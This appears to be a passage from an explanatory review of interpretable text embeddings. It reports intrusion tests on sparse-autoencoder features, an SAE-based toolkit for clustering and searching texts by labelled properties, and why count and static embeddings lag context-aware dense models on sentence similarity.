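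The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features and found 65% of the intruders, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They found more than 80% for a third of the features and less than 30% for about one in seven. Their accuracy on each feature correlated with Claude Sonnet 3.5's at about 0.85, though Claude tended to score lower. In Musil and Mareček's study of ICA axes, GPT-4 found more intruders than people did, which raised the worry that it was using patterns people couldn't see, but that seems less likely for Claude here.

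Paulo and Belrose also varied how strongly the passages activated the feature. People found 78% of the intruders when the passages came from the top tenth of activations, well above their overall average. In another version, four passages activated the feature very strongly and a fifth only weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so weak passages must often differ noticeably from strong ones. Park and colleagues used only strongly activating passages in their intrusion test, so their 86% probably overstates how readable the features are at ordinary strengths.

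### When labels improve the results

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in December 2025, presents a data analysis toolkit that uses labeled features to make possible some tasks that are difficult with dense vectors. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and an autoencoder extracts up to 65,536 features for every token. The text's vector records the highest value each feature reaches in the text. Because the features have labels, a user can keep only those that concern tone, for example.

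In one test, the researchers grouped 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems. Dense embeddings sorted them by subject, such as money or counting objects, and an embedding model that accepts instructions did much the same even when told to group by reasoning style. Keeping only the 500 features closest in meaning to "step by step reasoning" gave different groups. Solutions in one group used words such as "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight to the calculation.

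These groups were somewhat less distinct. A language model that saw only the groups' descriptions assigned solutions to the correct group 68% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the dense embedding's groups. But the dense embedding's groups divided solutions by subject, which would be of little use to someone studying reasoning style.

The researchers also searched six collections of 10,000 texts for properties such as tone or formatting. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about the problem, while the autoencoder's features returned one that itself kept repeating the same French phrase. The features generally matched or beat dense embeddings and keyword search, and combining them with the strongest dense method worked better still. The features did best on text similar to the autoencoder's training data. The researchers note that the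 features take more computation than dense embeddings and aren't designed to measure overall similarity.

### What changes when meaning depends on context

Labelled counts were only about two points behind word2vec on similarity tests for single words, but plain word counts trail AnglE by 30 points on similarity for whole texts. The fact that counts have labels isn't the main reason for this gap. GloVe, like AnglE, has no labels, yet it does no better than plain counts on retrieval, and BM25 beats it by almost 20 points.

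Counts and averaged GloVe vectors both ignore how words combine. Sun and colleagues give the example of a sentence about most people liking Apple and the same sentence with a negation added. Both methods give the two sentences similar vectors because nearly all the words are the same. Averaged BERT vectors take context into account but scored below plain counts on both similarity and retrieval, so context alone isn't enough. The strongest dense models have also been trained to place similar texts close together.

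Words with several meanings cause less trouble in these embeddings than in static vectors, where *polish* brought *warsaw* into the TASTE dimension. For the query "when does the fall start", Park and colleagues found that the matching features included one about solstices and equinoxes, while BM25 favoured a passage about how fast objects fall. Another matching feature was "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", so the features didn't completely separate the word's meanings.

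Labels are also harder to check than they were for count-based vectors. All the labelled methods here except word counts and BM25 get their values from a neural network. A reader can see that the network linked "Manhattan Project" with nightlife, but can't trace that value back to particular sentences, as they could with a PPMI value.
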